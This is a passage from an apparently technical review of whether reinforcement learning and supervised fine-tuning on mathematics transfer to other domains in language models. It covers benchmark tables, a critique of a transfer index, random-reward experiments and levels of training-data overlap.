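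They then tested all the models on 12 benchmarks in three groups: mathematics, other reasoning, and tasks that need little reasoning. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on long reasoning | Fine-tuning on direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
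| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench | Planning sequences of actions | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
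| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | Telling fact from invention | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score on every benchmark. Both kinds of supervised fine-tuning raised it on the same five benchmarks and lowered it on the other seven, including programming. These results are much more favourable to transfer than those of Hu and colleagues, though the two studies agree where their tests are similar. In both, reinforcement learning on mathematics improved programming and made little difference to medical questions. Most of the transfer that Huan and colleagues report is in science, programming and planning. Of these, Hu and colleagues tested only programming.

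Some losses after supervised fine-tuning look too large to be losses of knowledge. A model that only has to judge whether a statement is factual can score far above 2.3 percent by guessing. Huan and colleagues also report that a fine-tuned model answered a request for a resignation email with a long deliberation full of words like "Wait" and "Hmm". A model that replies to everything this way may never produce a short answer that a marking program can recognise. It is less useful for such tasks, but it may still know the answers.

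*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports a partial repeat from October 2026, using the same base model and essentially the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning again did severe damage, lowering instruction following from 66.2 to 22.0 percent. Reinforcement learning again raised scores in programming (29.4 to 35.3), science (42.4 to 47.3) and planning (54.3 to 66.1), but this time it lowered instruction following by 6.6 points and the score for telling fact from invention by 6.7.

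The repeat also included a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, trained the same way. Reinforcement learning left its programming score on LiveCodeBench almost unchanged and lowered its science score by 2.2 points and its planning score by 4.3. Gemma had gained only two to four points in mathematics, so there was less improvement to transfer. Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on most tests in both models, but the general rise across domains did not appear in both. One exception was science in the Qwen model, where supervised fine-tuning scored 56.1 percent and reinforcement learning scored 47.3.

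### How a transfer index reached 741 percent

Huan and colleagues wanted one number for how much of a model's improvement in mathematics carries over to other tasks, so that they could compare models of different kinds. Their Transferability Index starts with the relative gain on each benchmark:

relative gain = (new score − base score) / base score

They average the relative gains within each group of benchmarks and divide one average by another:

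index for other reasoning = (average relative gain in other reasoning / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

They calculate a second index in the same way for tasks that need little reasoning. A positive index is meant to show positive transfer. An index of 100 means that scores outside mathematics rose as much, in relative terms, as scores in mathematics.

The model fine-tuned on direct answers learned the least mathematics of the three, but its index for other reasoning was by far the highest, at 741.5. Its individual scores show why the index was so high.

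| Benchmark | Base score | New score | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 16.0 | +23.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 13.0 | +39.8% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 77.2 | +27.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 22.7 | −18.6% |
| **Average, mathematics** | | | **+18.0%** |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 48.7 | +14.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 23.5 | −20.9% |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 69.3 | +547.7% |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 35.0 | −6.9% |
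| **Average, other reasoning** | | | **+133.5%** |

Dividing 133.5 by 18.0 gives about 7.4, or 741 percent before rounding. This figure is inflated because the base score on ACPBench, the planning benchmark, was very low, which made the relative gain there very large, and because the divisor, the gain in mathematics, was small. Without ACPBench, the average for other reasoning is −4.5 percent and the index is about −25 percent. One benchmark out of four therefore determines whether this model shows very large positive transfer or moderate negative transfer.

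The low base score of 10.7 percent is doubtful, because the same base model scored 54.3 percent on ACPBench in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. The most likely reason is a difference in how the researchers asked the questions or read the answers. With a base score of 54.3 and everything else unchanged, the index would be about 20.

Removing the planning benchmark also reverses the ranking of the three models. The table uses the individual scores because some of the paper's summary figures do not match them. For example, the reported average for reinforcement learning on other reasoning is 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.

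| Training | Printed index | Index from the scores | Index without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| Fine-tuning on long reasoning | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| Fine-tuning on direct answers | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

Reinforcement learning ranks last of the three methods when all four benchmarks in this group are included, but first when ACPBench is excluded. The second ranking fits the individual scores much better, because only reinforcement learning improved scores on all four benchmarks.

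The index is also misleading when a model gets worse at both mathematics and everything else, because the two minus signs cancel and the result is positive. Nor does it measure the size of the gains, so a model that gains 1 percent everywhere and a model that doubles every score both get 100.

Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for models that other teams had released. On tasks needing little reasoning, all nine supervised fine-tuned models had a negative index, while four of the five main reinforcement learning models had a positive one. On other reasoning tasks, the two groups overlapped. Eight of the nine fine-tuned models had a positive index, and six scored 16.0 or more, higher than two of the reinforcement learning models (10.0 and 15.8). So even by this measure, most of the fine-tuned models carried some of their gains over to other reasoning tasks, and they mainly got worse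 at doing simple things in the expected way.

### Training on the model's own answers

One explanation for why supervised fine-tuning does more damage is that it trains the model on example answers it would not have written itself. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so the model never has to move far from what it already does.

Huan and colleagues measured how far each model had moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. If the trained model gives word w the probability p(w) and the base model gives it q(w), the divergence is

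D = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

The divergence is 0 when the two models agree exactly. Suppose there are only two possible words and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02, and if it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. The measured values cover about the same range. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence was 0.019 for the reinforcement learning model and 0.283 for the model fine-tuned on direct answers. On mathematics, it was 0.084 and 0.372.

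On a small word puzzle, Huan and colleagues also compared each model's word choices with the base model's preferences. The reinforcement learning model differed from the base model in 15 places, mostly at words that organise an argument, such as "now" and "define". The model fine-tuned on long reasoning differed in 390 places.

These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it, partly because the two methods differed in other ways. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was 50 times higher in supervised fine-tuning. Larger adjustments usually leave the parameters further from where they started.

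The later conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* changes one part of the training at a time to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of where the text came from. It concludes that transfer depends on whether the model trains on its own outputs (on-policy training), and that supervised learning also transfers when it is on-policy. This changes the practical lesson of the original study, since the poor transfer would come from training on solutions the model didn't write, rather than from learning from examples.

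*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) supports this with evidence from on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model corrects them. Small models trained this way on programming or science questions generally got better at mathematics too. The domain of the questions made little difference, and switching to a teacher from a different source had a larger effect. This makes any experiment that uses a teacher harder to interpret, because a teacher that is good at mathematics can pass on some of that ability through programming questions.

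The match between teacher and student may also affect transfer. In the October 2026 repeat, fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3-32B raised the smaller Qwen model's science score by 13.7 points but lowered Gemma's by 5.3.

Other studies also find this advantage for reinforcement learning but suggest it is more modest. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared models trained only on mathematics and found that reinforcement learning preserved other skills better, although absolute gains outside mathematics remained limited. A method that leaves other skills unchanged would outperform one that harms them, but it would not show transfer.

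Supervised fine-tuning can also transfer well. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles without adding any mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on puzzle solutions alone raised the share of hard olympiad problems the model solved within 32 attempts by 7 percentage points. With a modified form of reinforcement learning added, the share rose from 16.0 percent to 36.0 percent.

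Measured transfer can also depend on the length of training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that performance in other domains first fell during supervised fine-tuning, then recovered and finally improved, so an experiment that stops early will show a drop. Hu and colleagues found no such recovery in reinforcement learning. In a longer run on mathematics, the drop in performance outside mathematics grew from 0.31 points after 100 training steps to 1.47 points after 1,200.

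### What a good measure of transfer needs

The problem with the Transferability Index is that it divides by numbers that may be close to zero. Reporting absolute gains in percentage points next to the original scores avoids this. Hu and colleagues use absolute gains for their main results, but the relative gains in their appendix have the same problem. The average relative gain in the training domains is 347 percent, and about four fifths of that comes from the 5,030 percent gain of a single model, the Absolute Zero Reasoner whose base model scored 0.5 percent on MBPP. Hu and colleagues take the larger figures as further support for their conclusion, but those figures mostly reflect a few tiny denominators.

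Absolute gains can mislead when the base model fails for reasons unrelated to ability. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13 percent to 55 percent after supervised fine-tuning, then to 65 percent after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the low starting score largely to the base model's failure to put answers in the required form, which fine-tuning taught it to do. The rise from 55 to 65 is therefore better evidence of transfer than the rise from 13 to 55. Giving the base model a few worked examples of the answer format before testing it could reduce this problem.

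A transfer figure also needs a comparison with the gain from training on the target domain itself. A two-point gain in programming from mathematics training is impressive if programming training adds three points, but not if it adds 30. The comparison can also show that the method does not raise scores in a domain even with direct training, as Hu and colleagues found for knowledge-based subjects.

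Training in one domain sometimes raises scores in another about as much as training in the target domain does. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 20 points whichever domain was used. Since puzzles and mathematics problems produced about the same gain, it seems more likely that training in any of the four domains brought out an ability the model already had from pretraining than that the gain from puzzles was far transfer. On the logic and puzzle tests, by contrast, only training on the same kind of problem helped much. It is better to report the gain from another domain beside the gain from the target domain than to divide the first by the second to get a transfer rate, because the ratio would bring back the problem of small denominators.

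Even a sound comparison depends on how many attempts the model gets. Most scores measure accuracy in a single attempt, but *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also counted the problems a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.7 to 33.5 percent, but the share of problems it ever solved fell from 90 to 83 percent. It solved some problems more reliably but no longer solved a few others. On BoxNet, a task outside mathematics that the base model rarely solved, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and the share solved at least once rose from 34 to 51 percent. A rise in both is better evidence that training did more than make existing successes more frequent, although very rare successes could also have become common enough to appear within 1,024 attempts.

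Finally, researchers need to repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements such as the order of the problems, because each seed produces a different model. Hu and colleagues' significance test estimates how likely a difference in scores would be if the trained and base models were equally good. It does not cover variation between training runs, and a difference that is real for one trained model may not recur in the next. The test also counts 16 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems as 480 separate questions, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

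After one pass through the training data, the main mathematics model scored 87.1 percent on MATH-500, but the model from the longer run scored 72.6 percent at the same point, below the base model's 84.2. Scores outside mathematics fell by 1.81 points for the main model and by 0.92 at the 600-step point of the longer run. Whether chance or some difference in the testing set-up caused these discrepancies, they are as large as many of the transfer effects under study. Small benchmarks add to the uncertainty. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the main model's gain of 3.7 points means that it solved six more of them.

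The two Qwen experiments differ even more. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 13.0 to 55.7 percent in the study by Huan and colleagues, and from 14.3 to 33.1 percent in the October 2026 repeat.

Some recent studies do repeat their training with several seeds. The work on counterexamples used four, and its MATH-500 scores varied by only one or two points, so the ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is very unlikely to be chance variation between runs. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) used five base models and three seeds to compare training on problems that share a method with the test problems with training on problems that share their topic. Sharing the method helped more in all 40 comparisons.

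## Why do some domains help others while some do not?

Training on one domain rarely helps every other domain equally. Researchers show which domains help which in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test. Hu and colleagues' matrix covered three training domains, and later studies have built larger ones.

### A matrix of six domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues built one of the largest such matrices in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Their collection, Guru, holds 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (working out a program's output or input) and tables (answering questions from tables). They used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for each domain, on 3,000 problems from that domain, and one more copy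 on all 18,000 problems together.

Mathematics, programming and science scores rose after training on almost any domain. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the model had trained on that same domain. Within a domain, scores rose more on easier tests. Scores on MATH-500 and HumanEval rose readily after training on other domains, those on the harder AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench rose much less, and those on Chollet's abstract puzzles hardly rose at all. A 32-billion-parameter model showed nearly the same pattern.

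Cheng and colleagues published the detailed matrix as a heat map, where warmer colours mean larger gains. They scaled the colours separately for each column, from its worst result to its best, so a reader can compare two training domains on the same test but not the gains on two different tests. For example, if three training domains raise scores on one test by 20, 18 and 10 points and on another by 2, 1.8 and 1 points, both columns get identical colours. The coldest cell marks the smallest gain in its column, which may still be a real gain. A coarser chart of absolute gains shows the same split between the two groups of domains.

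The researchers also kept the version of the model from each training run that had the best average over the 13 tests in the matrix. This slightly inflates the scores in every row. Each test has at most 200 questions, so small differences within a column mean little.

The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. When the team trained on difficult mathematics instead of a mixture, the AIME 2024 score rose from 15.8 to 21.7 percent, but the score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, fell from 82.3 to 73.1 percent. The score on the harder programming test barely changed.

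*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulation, one of the unreceptive domains in Guru, can benefit from training on another domain. This newer study used a similar set of six domains and a smaller, more recent model, Qwen3-1.7B, with 1,000 problems per domain. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. Mathematics, the domain researchers use most, was among the least helpful to the others. The two studies used different models and data, so a domain's ability to benefit from others is probably not fixed.

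Yang and colleagues also tried to predict transfer from the training process itself. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how changing each parameter would change the loss, the quantity that training reduces. If the model takes a small training step on domain A, the effect on domain B is roughly

loss on B after the step ≈ loss on B before − η (g_A · g_B)

A small training step on domain A reduces the loss on domain B by about η g_A · g_B, where η is the learning rate and g_A · g_B is the dot product of the two domains' gradients. With two parameters, g_A = (0.3, 0.4), g_B = (0.4, 0.3) and η = 0.1, the loss on B falls by about 0.1 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.024. If g_B were (0.4, −0.3), the dot product would be 0 and training on A would not reduce the loss on B. One team estimated how well the domains' gradients aligned and trained more often on domains that aligned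 with the rest, which improved average accuracy over 14 benchmarks by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The formula holds only for small steps, and it doesn't explain why the gradients of two domains align.

### Generated puzzles

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time, with three runs for each comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

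| Trained on | Algebra | Algorithmic | ARC puzzles | Arithmetic | Cognition | Games | Geometry | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 23.8 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 29.6 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 19.8 |
| Algebra | – | 20.7 | 4.2 | 46.1 | – | 9.2 | – | – |
| Algorithmic tasks | 52.9 | – | – | 45.2 | – | – | 23.2 | – |
| Logic | – | 16.4 | – | – | 24.9 | 7.6 | – | 28.9 |
| Games | 45.6 | – | 4.3 | – | 24.7 | – | 6.8 | 22.5 |

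Training on algorithmic tasks, which involve searching and following procedures, raised algebra scores by 29.1 percentage points and geometry scores by 22.3, though Stojanovski and colleagues print these gains with percent signs. The algebra score more than doubled, and the geometry score became 28 times as high, mostly because it started near zero.

The strangest result is that training on games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, even though the model learned little about games. Its reward levelled off early in games training, and in a separate experiment its accuracy on a game it had not practised rose only from 0 to 3.3 percent. The researchers suggest that games teach a model to satisfy several constraints at once, which algebra also requires. But a model that hardly learned to play is unlikely to have learned much about constraints.

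Part of the gain may come from learning to put answers in the required format. The training procedure gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for using that format. The table reports only correctness, but a checker may mark a correct answer wrong if its format is wrong. Format cannot explain everything, since algorithmic and games training both rewarded it, yet geometry rose by 22.3 points after algorithmic training and 6.0 after games training.

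The researchers also trained two models on generated mathematics puzzles and tested them on the MATH competition problems. The Qwen model rose from 48.5 to 58.2 percent, but Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 45.1 to 46.2. The effect of this training therefore depended heavily on the starting model.

### The order of training

The order in which a model trains on two domains can greatly change the results. *When Domains Interact*, which found that training on any of four domains raised mathematics scores, also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on pairs of domains in both orders. It used the graduate-level GPQA as its science test.

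| Training | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| That domain only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

Training on mathematics after science lowered science scores by 12.9 points compared with training on science alone, while training on mathematics first raised them by 2.5 points. The loss is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but the gain could be. GPQA's hardest and most widely used version has 198 questions, so 2.5 points is about five questions.

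Forgetting, in which later training overwrites what the model learned earlier, cannot fully explain the loss. The mathematics score was also lower when mathematics came last, at 77.8 instead of 82.8, so science training had apparently left the model less able to learn mathematics. The logic score also fell in both orders, by 5.1 points when science training came after logic and by 7.6 when it came before. *When Domains Interact* does not establish the cause.

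The science figures may also partly reflect how the model presented its answers. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent, but the untrained model scored only 8 to 11 percent. It must often have failed to give an answer that the checking program could read. Training on mathematics alone raised its score to 19.6 percent, still below chance, so this gain is poor evidence of better scientific reasoning.

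Mixing the domains avoided most of the damage. A single run on mathematics, science and logic together averaged 71.9 percent over the three tests, whereas the worst order, science then mathematics then logic, averaged 56.3. The mixed run scored 95.4 percent in logic, but the paper gives both 88.1 and 97.7 for training on logic alone, so the size of any advantage there is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also found that a simple mixture did at least about as well as training on any single domain.

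### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three main explanations for transfer between domains, and each predicts a different pattern in the matrix.

| Explanation | What training on one domain does | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared steps | Teaches steps that the other domain also needs | Gains in individual cells, where the two domains have steps in common |
| General habits | Teaches a way of working, such as checking answers or using a calculator | Gains along whole rows, because a useful habit helps on many tests |
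| Elicitation | Brings out an ability that the model already had from pretraining | Gains down whole columns, because almost any training brings out the same ability |

The explanations are compatible, and a single gain may have several causes.

Shared steps could explain why tables helped simulation much more than mathematics did, and why algorithmic tasks helped geometry more than games did. They also fit the earlier finding that problems with a shared method help each other more than problems with a shared topic. If shared steps explain a gain, the model has practised part of the new task, and the gain should disappear on tasks that share no steps with the training. But shared steps are easy to find after the fact, as Thorndike's elements were. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers listed the steps in each domain and predicted the transfer matrix before measuring it.

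### General habits and tool use

If a habit explains a gain, the model has learned something that could help with unfamiliar problems that the habit suits. Tool use is the easiest habit to study because researchers can see when a model does it. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a code interpreter, which runs programs they write and returns the output. They trained the models only on mathematics, then tested them on other subjects.

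| Model | GPQA (science) | TheoremQA (applying theorems) | WebInstruct (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, no tool | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 |
| With the tool, before this training | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 |
| With the tool, after this training | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 |
| 32 billion parameters, no tool | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| With the tool, before this training | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
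| With the tool, after this training | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 |

Both models did worse with the tool until they learned to use it. After training, they scored higher on all three tests than they had without the tool, and the larger model gained more on science. In one example, a model writes a short program to solve a chemistry problem about gas pressures, much as it would for a mathematics problem.

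Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to patterns of tool use that don't depend on the subject. Their main results don't include a model trained on the same mathematics without the tool, so the effect of learning to use the tool is hard to separate from the other effects of reinforcement learning. They report that performance improved in philosophy as well as physics. Calculation is rarely useful in philosophy, so some of the gain probably had another source.

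*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training models on ordinary chat requests raised their mathematics and programming scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. The chat training used a reward model (a second model that scores the quality of answers) in place of an automatic check. Chat requests share few specific steps with competition mathematics, so shared steps are unlikely to explain the gains. The models may have learned general habits of giving complete, careful answers, or the training may have brought out mathematical ability they already had. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with training on mathematics with an automatic check doing much less for the quality of open-ended answers.

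The habit that transfers can also be as trivial as putting the answer in a box. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared released models trained on mathematics with their base models on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Evaluation programs usually search a model's text for its final answer, and some look only inside a marked box. On one question, both models chose the correct option, B, but the base model wrote it in a sentence and the trained model put it in a box. A program that read only boxes therefore marked the base model wrong and the trained model right.

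Lyu scored the same outputs again with a program that reads an answer in either place. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82 percent of it came from a change in format. The share was 77 percent when language models read the responses independently. For a 32-billion-parameter pair it was only 2 percent, because the base model already used the box when asked. These percentages apply to the evaluation programs Lyu chose, and published gains may contain more or less of this effect. But they show that a model can appear to improve across a whole row of a transfer matrix because it has learned where to write its answer.

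### Random and wrong rewards

The strongest evidence for elicitation comes from experiments in which the reward taught the model almost nothing about mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on mathematics problems for 300 steps with five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
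|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| A random draw, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

When a model was trained and tested on mathematics, random rewards raised its score by 21 points, almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. A similar gain after training on logic puzzles therefore need not mean that the model learned any mathematics from the puzzles.

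Shao and colleagues found that the training brought out the model's ability to reason in code. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95 percent. When the researchers instead made the untrained model begin each answer by saying that it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent, presumably because that model had never learned to reason well in code.

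Random rewards have an effect because GRPO, the training method, clips each update, which limits how far it can change the probability of any word. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely. Without clipping, these changes should cancel out on average when the rewards are random. Shao and colleagues show that with clipping they don't cancel, and argue that the net change favours what the model was already likely to write. When they removed the clipping, the model's scores went up in some runs and down in others.

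The effect depended on the model. Random and wrong rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models and lowered some of their scores. Even for Qwen, all the flawed rewards helped much less on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. Scores there changed by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

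### Replies to the random-reward experiments

Other researchers agree that the scores rose but disagree about why. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, think that Qwen had memorised many of the test questions and that training helped it recall the answers. They repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the scores, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They also found that Qwen's base model scored much higher on MATH-500 without the template that presents a question as part of a conversation. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to that score.

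*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation with measurements of activity inside the model. It reports the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both clipping and memorisation as explanations for the gains from random rewards. It argues that its training problems do not overlap with the listed sources of Qwen's training data, but this answers only part of the objection, because Wu and colleagues were concerned about the test questions. The paper attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, since a model that is usually right writes few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

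Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated these explanations better by using OLMo-2, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. They generated new arithmetic word problems, so memorised answers could not help. They then gave each copy 500 steps of reinforcement learning with either correct or random rewards.

| Data the model had seen | Starting score (%) | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
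|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens of pretraining | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3,896 billion tokens, the end of pretraining | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| A further 5 billion tokens of midtraining | 13.5 | – | 26.8 |

(The dashes mark figures that the paper's main account leaves out.) Early in pretraining, no reward helped the model learn the task. By the end of pretraining, the model could learn it quickly from correct rewards but gained little from random ones. Soon after midtraining began, random rewards were enough in half of the runs, and four of those runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. The model had seen only about 0.1 percent more text by then, so the kind of text used in midtraining, which was task-focused, probably mattered more than the amount.

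Mao and colleagues also showed that the model's state matters separately from the quality of its answers. They trained the copies from the end of pretraining and the start of midtraining on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. The later copy gained 4.5 points on average with one set of answers and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier copy gained 0.6 and 2.9. Both copies had the same number of correct answers rewarded by chance, so that number cannot explain the difference.

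In another experiment, the team replaced every question with random pieces of text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. The best of 32 runs with random rewards rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 percent. The training contained no mathematics problems and no information about correct answers, so the successful runs' gains must have come from abilities the model already had.

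These gains are unreliable. Across the 12 midtrained copies, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. The researchers also accept that the model may have only become more reliable at producing answers it could already find. Still, the experiments show that memorised test questions cannot fully explain the gains, even if they account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

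### What elicitation can and cannot explain

Elicitation explains why mathematics gains from almost any training, since Qwen's pretraining included a great deal of it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the same is true of programming and science, and they think logic, simulation and tables gained little from other domains because pretraining had covered them less. Their explanation is a guess, because Qwen's pretraining data are not public. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they infer that a domain had little coverage because it gained little.

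Cheng and colleagues also found support in the number of problems a model solved at least once in many attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained one after 64 attempts, so training had mostly made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. On zebra puzzles, a kind of house puzzle that OMEGA also used, the trained model stayed ahead. Guru's 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4 percent on these puzzles, whereas three models that other teams had trained from the same base, mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1.0 percent or less. This looks like a new skill that required practice on logic puzzles. Counting problems solved at least once is not decisive, because the count also depends on how randomly a model chooses its words.

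Elicitation does not explain why the source domain often matters as well. If training only brought out an ability the model already had, tables and mathematics should have helped simulation about equally. Elicitation also does not explain why the order of training matters, unless some kinds of training make existing abilities harder to use.

If most of a gain is elicited, the model had the ability before the new training began. That ability may be quite general, but the gain does not show that the training made it more general. How much other training can bring out then depends on what pretraining covered. If a problem has a feature the model has never seen, other training can only bring out what the model can do with the familiar parts. The nearest example is the copy of OLMo-2 pretrained on only 34 billion tokens, which even correct rewards did not help.

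Elicited abilities can still apply to new content. Mao and colleagues also tested questions about invented facts. Some of the questions required the model to look up one fact and use it to find another. Random rewards again helped later copies of the model more than earlier ones. The model could not have remembered the invented facts, but the words and the lookup operation had both appeared many times in its pretraining data.

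## How can transfer be told apart from overlap with the training data?

Almost every test of a language model overlaps somewhat with its training data, even the questions about invented facts. At one extreme, the model has already seen the test question with its answer, and a good score shows memory. At the other, it has only learned a useful habit from the training data, such as checking each step, and a good score comes close to showing what people mean by general ability. Anyone who wants to credit a score to transfer has to find out how much the test overlaps with the training data and decide how much overlap is too much.

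### Five levels of overlap

Suppose a test includes the question "A train travels 120 kilometres in 2 hours. What is its average speed?" The training data could overlap with this question at any of five levels.

| Level | What the training data contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical question | The same words | The question about the train |
| 2. Reworded or translated question | The same question in other words or another language | "Un train parcourt 120 kilomètres en 2 heures. Quelle est sa vitesse moyenne ?" |
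| 3. Same template | Nearly the same words with other numbers or names | "A bus travels 210 kilometres in 3 hours. What is its average speed?" |
| 4. Same method | A different question with the same solution | "A tap fills a 300-litre tank in 5 hours. How many litres flow in each hour?" |
| 5. Same habit of reasoning | Problems that reward the same way of working | Long calculations whose solutions check every step |

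Contamination means overlap at the first two levels, though the boundaries between levels are not sharp. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training item a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question. This covers rewordings and harder training problems that include the test question as a special case.

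Few researchers would defend a test whose questions were in the training data, but the third and fourth levels are more controversial. On a lenient view, transfer begins as soon as the model has to work out an answer it has not seen. A student who has learned to divide distance by time and applies this to a new train journey has learned what the teacher intended. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) take roughly this view in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, where they regard a strategy as generalisable if the model draws on many documents that show how to solve a kind of problem, rather than on a few that contain the answer. Thorndike's theory also fits this view, since it implies that nothing would transfer to a test that shared no elements with the training.

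On a strict view, a transfer test is still flawed if its problems can be solved by a method found in the training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and excludes both memorised answers and steps copied from training. Chollet's objection to skill gained by adding training data also applies, because a developer could supply one method after another until the training covered the whole test.

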